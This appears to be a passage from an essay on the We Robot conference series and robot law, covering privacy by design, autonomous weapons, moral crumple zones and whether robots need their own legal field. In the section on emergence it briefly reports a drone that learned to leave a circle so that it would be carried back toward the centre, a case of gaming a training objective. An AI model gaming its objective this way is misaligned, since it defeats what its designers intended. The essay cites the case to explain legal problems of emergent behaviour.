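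Ian Danforth's plan for pet robots that share tricks through a central server shows what such a standard would have to address. A company could collect video from every home and train the robots on it, or let each robot learn at home and send back only what it had learned. The second design reveals much less about the household, but it also leaves fewer records for investigating an accident, which are the records Hubbard wanted robots to keep.

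Audience members were right to ask Danforth about data. In 2020, test versions of an iRobot vacuum cleaner took intimate photographs inside people's homes, including one of a woman on the toilet. Workers hired to label the images posted some in private groups on social media. iRobot said the testers had agreed to the collection of data, but they can hardly have expected workers to share the images this way.

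The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, made a version of privacy by design compulsory. Under Article 25, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must build in suitable safeguards. By default, it may process only the data it needs for each specific purpose. If Danforth's robots could share tricks without sending video, the company would have to leave video uploading off unless the owner chose to turn it on. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly for breaching Article 25 by making child users' accounts public by default.

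However, the duty falls on whoever controls the data, and the regulation only encourages manufacturers to design products that make compliance possible. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to Podsiadla's proposal. From December 2027, companies that sell connected products in the EU must design them to process only the data they need for their intended purpose. Someone still has to decide what data a robot needs, and a company that gives its purpose as "improving our robots" could try to justify collecting almost anything.

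AJung Moon and Ergun Calisgan, who sat on the same panel, took a different approach to such choices and asked the public. They belonged to the Open Roboethics initiative, whose pilot project is the subject of a chapter in *Robot Law*. The group asked people what a robot that needs to use a lift should do when somebody else is waiting for the same lift, and used the answers to program a real robot. The best behaviour might depend on whether the other person uses a wheelchair or how urgent the robot's errand is. No law covers this situation, and an engineer working alone might not think of these factors.

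This method suits questions of manners, where following the majority does little harm. It works less well where a minority, such as wheelchair users, needs protection. The people who answer an online survey may also differ from those who will meet the robot. In 2015 the initiative polled about a thousand people in 54 countries about autonomous weapons, and 67 per cent wanted an international ban on all of them.

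### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It does not have to learn, so many such weapons would not count as autonomous in Karnow's sense. Israel's Harpy, for example, is a flying munition from the 1990s that searches an area for enemy radar and dives into any it finds. In November 2012, five months before the Stanford meeting, the Pentagon issued a directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The same month, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

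The conference's final panel, "Off the War Path", covered both positions. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia, opposed a ban. They expected armies to automate gradually, first adding better sensors, then faster defences against missiles, and then weapons that need less and less supervision. They saw no obvious place to draw a line in this process. They wanted governments to apply the existing laws of war at each step. Those laws require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbid attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Countries would review each new weapon under these rules, publish their standards and gradually agree on common ones.

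Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School and a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. In his view, the laws of war not only prescribe results but also assume that a person will consider whether there is good reason to kill someone, much as a criminal trial assumes a judge or jury. He argued that a machine can follow a procedure without understanding what a human life is worth, so a death that no person has decided on is arbitrary even if the target was lawful.

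Anderson and Waxman replied that human judgement in war is often poor. Soldiers get frightened, tired and angry, so if machines could make fewer mistakes, banning them would mean more civilian deaths. They also doubted that a ban would work, because countries could secretly keep the necessary software or disagree about which weapons the ban covered. They argued that a government would still be responsible for the weapons it used, even if no individual soldier could be put on trial.

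Asaro answered the point about mistakes by arguing that technology can help people make better decisions without replacing them. An army could use precise sensors to warn an operator about civilians and still let the operator decide. He also rejected the idea that gradual automation makes it impossible to draw a line, because a rule requiring a person to decide on each use of lethal force would apply however advanced the weapon was. He thought such a rule would be easier to establish before armies came to depend on autonomous weapons.

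The speeding experiment gives some support to Asaro. The students had an exact limit and exact measurements and still disagreed, while the rule against excessive civilian harm has no numbers. A programmer would have to decide in advance how many civilian deaths a given target was worth. But this is mainly a problem for weapons used near civilians. It matters much less for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and Anderson and Waxman made a good point that a broad ban might also prohibit useful defensive weapons.

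Drones in Ukraine have since shown how gradual the change can be. On some of them, an operator picks the target and software steers the last part of the flight, so jamming the radio link does not stop the attack. These drones would satisfy a rule that a human must select the target, but the operator can no longer call off the attack if a civilian appears.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that supports a ban on autonomous weapons, launched in London two weeks after the conference. Countries first discussed these weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In 2019 they agreed on non-binding principles, including that the existing laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2021 the International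 Committee of the Red Cross proposed a compromise to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people and restrict the rest. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026.

The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 countries in a General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging negotiators to finish the elements of an agreement, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. The expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, and the existing laws of war, which Anderson and Waxman wanted to rely on, are still the rules that bind every country.

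## What did the conference series do for robot law?

We Robot gave people working on robot law somewhere to test their papers almost every year, and many of those papers became chapters and articles that other scholars cite. There is much less evidence that the conference changed what courts or legislatures do.

### From Miami to Berlin

The conference returned to Miami in April 2014 and went to the University of Washington in Seattle in 2015. Miami, Yale and Stanford hosted the next three meetings, and later hosts included Ottawa and Boston. Because of Covid, the 2020 meeting was held online and moved from April to September. The organisers skipped 2024 to return to an April schedule, as Grossman explains in net.wars' *Catoptromancy* (2025). Windsor, Ontario, hosted the 2025 meeting. The fourteenth meeting, in Berlin in April 2026, was the first full conference outside North America. Oxford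 will host the fifteenth from 22 to 24 April 2027, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027*.

Engineers regularly used the meetings to show lawyers how little a robot perceives. At Windsor, Jason Millar and AJung Moon had six people act as one robot, one as the brain and five as sensors, and ordered it to find a purple shirt. The sensors could detect things only as far as their fingertips. Moon also described a student's robot that kept missing a croissant by 30 centimetres because its sensor was slow and it moved half a second too early. A lawyer arguing about whether a designer was careless needs to know that such small errors can determine what a robot does.

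No title on the 2013 programme includes the phrase "artificial intelligence", although Karnow's paper was about machines that learn. Of the 15 papers on We Robot's Berlin programme, nine mention AI or language models in their titles and five mention robots, including one that mentions both. The shift towards AI began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Grossman, summarising the 2019 meeting, described the real danger as less the robot than the "pile of math that does some stuff", and by September 2022 speakers were talking about "sociotechnical systems", or machines and the people and organisations around them.

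Some of the 2013 subjects came up again in Berlin. Hicks had worried at Stanford about makers locking the software in robots, and in Berlin Ryota Akasaka of the University of Osaka spoke on the right to repair AI. Liability was still prominent, with Paternolli and Calo's paper on AI agents and a proposal for "AI risk bonds". No title mentioned autonomous weapons, which had a whole panel in 2013.

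### From conference papers to books

The speeding-ticket experiment was the second of three papers by the same researchers at consecutive We Robot meetings. In 2012 they surveyed what governments could automate, from a harmless notice to a lethal strike, and asked whether people would still be free if nobody could break the law. According to Sousa e Silva, they thought automation could bring advantages with the right safeguards, but that society was not ready for it. The 2013 experiment gave them evidence of how much discretion a programmer has. The 2014 programme lists their third paper, "A Conservation Theory of Governance for Automated Law Enforcement", which led to their 2015 article on keeping some inefficiency in automated law enforcement. Mary Anne Franks, a Miami law professor, was the discussant for both the 2012 and 2014 papers.

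Calo, Froomkin and Kerr edited many of the early papers into the 2016 book. Of the 14 chapters in *Robot Law*, eight began at the 2012 meeting and four at Stanford in 2013:

| Subject at Stanford in 2013 | Chapter in *Robot Law* |
|---|---|
| Karnow on tort and machine intelligence | Chapter 3 |
| Moon, Calisgan and colleagues on the Open Roboethics pilot | Chapter 6, on the robot that uses a lift |
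| Cooper on licensing open robotics | Chapter 7, with a new title |
| Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti on speeding tickets | Chapter 11 |
| Smith on driverless cars and liability | None, but Smith wrote chapter 4, on the language lawyers and engineers use |
| Asaro on banning autonomous weapons | None under the 2013 title, but Asaro wrote chapter 14, on robotic weapons |
| Wu on risk management | None |
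| Podsiadla on privacy by design | None |
| Anderson and Waxman on regulating autonomous weapons | None |

A second volume followed in May 2025. Its contributors came mostly from We Robot, according to the University of Miami's *Professor A. Michael Froomkin edits second volume of Robot Law* (2025). Kerr had died in 2019, and Kristen Thomasen, who had presented a paper on robotic interrogation in 2012, joined Calo and Froomkin as an editor.

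One chapter in the second volume suggests that a discussant can help develop a paper. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton brought a paper on free speech rights for AI to the 2016 meeting, and Robohub's *Considering the future of law and robotics* (2016) lists Margot Kaminski as the discussant. Kaminski is a co-author of the chapter, which is on the same subject.

### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish, then at the research institute Data & Society, presented one of the series' best-known ideas, the "moral crumple zone", in 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, even if that person had little control, and so protect the system and its makers.

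One of Elish's examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but automation had helped make such mistakes likely.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Attendees at Stanford discussed Elish's idea again the next month. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The outcome fits Elish's account, especially since Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off whenever its own software was driving. But investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The idea of a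 moral crumple zone is a good reason to ask who else contributed to an accident, but a court can't determine from it how much blame the operator deserves.

### Is a robot different from a computer?

A separate field of robot law needs some justification. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, told a conference on Internet law that the subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". He argued that a course collecting all the cases about horse sales, veterinary treatment and people kicked by horses would miss the general principles behind them.

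In "Robotics and the New Cyberlaw", a paper for the 2014 meeting, Calo tried to show that robots were different. Cyberlaw is the study of how law applies to the Internet. David Post, a leading cyberlaw scholar, was the discussant. The published version, *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015), defined a robot much as Anderson had, by its ability to sense, process and act. A laptop with a camera can sense and process, but it doesn't act on its surroundings.

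Calo thought three qualities of robots would cause trouble for the law. One is embodiment, which lets software do physical harm. When computers lost people's work, courts limited liability partly by refusing compensation for purely economic losses, but that rule would not protect a company whose robot broke someone's arm.

Emergence means that a robot finds ways of doing things that nobody planned. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) gives the example of a drone that engineers were training to fly to the middle of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone learned to leave the circle because being carried back got it closer to the middle.

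Calo's third quality, social valence, is people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were alive. He cites a soldier in Iraq who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to "rescue" a damaged robot. American courts may compensate someone hurt while rescuing a person, but generally not while rescuing a possession. Calo asks whether that rule still makes sense if people predictably become attached to robots.

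Calo considered a technology exceptional if the law or its institutions must change systematically to keep the same balance of values. He did not think a few new rules justified a new field. Railways arguably met Calo's test by speeding the spread of negligence law, and radio led to a new federal agency. For robots, he suggested relying less on foreseeability and perhaps creating a Federal Robotics Commission to advise other agencies. The Department of Transportation, for example, had needed NASA engineers to investigate drivers' claims that their Toyotas were accelerating on their own.

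Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor and a discussant at the 2014 meeting, admired Calo's account but rejected the idea of essential qualities. Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, argued that what lawyers notice about a technology depends on how people use it and on existing law. Thirty years earlier, people might have said that a mobile phone's essential feature was making calls away from home. Physical injury stands out with robots partly because courts and Congress have already limited liability for many other harms caused by software.

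Balkin also saw no sharp line between robots and AI, since a trading program can destabilise a market without touching anyone. He wrote about a "substitution effect" instead of social valence, in which people use machines in place of humans or animals for some purposes but not others. He expected owners to exploit this. A company might claim the rights to a novel its machine wrote, then deny responsibility when the machine defamed someone.

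The novelist and technology campaigner Cory Doctorow doubted that robots were a separate category. In *Why it is not possible to regulate robots* (The Guardian, 2014), he described a robot as "basically a computer that causes some physical change in the world", a definition that included his own blender, which had a heating element and a programmable timer. Doctorow argued that rules about what instructions owners may give their robots would fail because nobody knows how to make a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones. He preferred measures such as public code reviews, conditions set by insurers and a kind of driving test for self-driving cars.

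His objection works well against attempts to control what software people run, including parts of Cooper's licence. It works less well against Calo's broader claim, because a driving test for self-driving cars is itself a rule for robots that no one would apply to ordinary software such as a spreadsheet.

Suppose a care robot tells a patient to skip a dose of medicine, and a phone app gives another patient the same bad advice. Doctorow would say both cases are about software, and Balkin would say the robot and the app are both standing in for a nurse. Calo could reply that people may trust the robot more. He reports that Carnegie Mellon had to make its nursing robot, Pearl, more humanlike so that patients would follow its advice about exercise and pills. But Balkin pointed out that people can also become attached to software that talks, so this doesn't clearly separate robots from apps. Direct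 physical harm is a clearer difference, since only the robot could drop a patient.

Contributors to *Robot Law* also disagreed about how much a robot's appearance should matter. Neil Richards and Bill Smart warned against the "android fallacy" of letting a machine's human shape decide its legal treatment. For example, a maker's liability should not change because a humanoid chauffeur drives the car instead of a hidden computer. Kate Darling argued that the law might protect social robots from abuse, much as it protects animals, partly because cruelty to them could encourage cruelty to people. The two positions are compatible if the law protects robots only for the sake of the people who react to them.

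Balkin expected robots and AI to become harder to separate, and that has held up well. The Berlin programme mixes the two freely, and the EU's new liability rules treat software as a product whether or not it has a body. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey later argued in the Cornell Law Review (vol. 105, issue 2) that there may be no right definition of a robot and that laws should, where possible, regulate "verbs, not nouns". Calo's three qualities are still useful as questions to ask about a machine, even if they don't define a separate class of machines.

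### Did the series build the field?

The best evidence that the series influenced scholars is in acknowledgements and footnotes. Lemley and Casey presented their work on remedies in a short session at Stanford Law School's *We Robot 2018* and thanked the participants when they published it. Three of the eight works they cite as part of a "growing body of scholarship" are directly linked to the series: Calo's article, Balkin's reply and Darling's chapter. Much related work came from elsewhere, including others of the eight on subjects such as discrimination by algorithms. Cofone (2018) based a framework for classifying AI systems on Calo's three qualities, and is now on the committee for the Oxford meeting.

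Calo's article also changed between the conference and publication. In the abstract of the 2014 draft, which Boing Boing printed, Calo wrote that cyberlaw "can and should evolve" to deal with robots. In the published article, he concluded that robot law should become a separate field. Post may have had some influence, since Calo credits him with a point about how the Internet is governed. But Calo also thanks audiences at Yale, Fordham, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so the change can't be attributed to We Robot alone.

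Several people who gave papers in 2012 made careers in the field. Katie Szilagyi, now at the University of Manitoba, and Millar, at the University of Ottawa, were on the Berlin programme committee. Moon, now at McGill University, co-wrote one Berlin paper and was the discussant for another. These examples are biased in the conference's favour, because people who lost interest in robot law do not appear on later programmes. The evidence that We Robot influenced teaching is weaker. Calo tried out his article in university seminars, but that does not show that law schools created courses because of the conference.

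Robot law also developed outside the conference. Calo cites articles from 1985 and 1991 on whether machines could have rights or consciousness, and Ugo Pagallo published *The Laws of Robots* in 2013. Pagallo co-wrote a paper for the Berlin conference, whose committee included Sabine Gless, co-editor with Whalen-Bridge of a separate Cambridge volume, *Human–Robot Interaction in Law and Its Narratives*. The conference therefore attracted established scholars and also helped new ones.

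Lawyers would probably have written about robots without the conference. By the time Calo published his article, dozens of American states had laws about robots, and some law firms had robotics practices. A researcher could isolate the conference's effect by comparing the later work of people whose proposals it narrowly accepted with that of people whose proposals it narrowly rejected. Without such a comparison, it is reasonable to say that We Robot brought scattered work together and improved some of it, but not that robot law would have failed to develop without it.

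### Courts and legislatures

In *Robots in American Law*, presented at the University of Miami's *2016 We Robot*, Calo looked at how judges had handled cases involving robots. One tax case depended on whether a robot can "perform". In another, the court had to decide whether salvagers had taken possession of a wreck by sending an uncrewed submarine down to it. Calo (2016) concluded that judges generally had poor and increasingly outdated views of robots, which suggests that four years of conferences had done little to educate them.

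Patrick Lin, a philosopher who endorsed the first *Robot Law* volume, was far too optimistic when he said he would be surprised if any robotics case in the following decade or so did not refer to it. Judges have little reason to consult a collection of essays when a precedent is enough.

Some policymakers attended. Aaron Mannes, who worked at the Department of Homeland Security, presented a paper in 2016 on institutions for governing robots, and the Canadian senator Kim Pate was on the programme in 2018 for a session about AI companions for prisoners in solitary confinement. But their attendance is weak evidence that the series influenced legislation, and as of December 2026 the United States has no Federal Robotics Commission.

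The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive contains rules close to what Karnow, Smith and Cooper discussed at Stanford. But the European Commission had its own expert group on liability for new technologies, which reported in 2019, so the drafters could have arrived at these rules without reading any We Robot papers.
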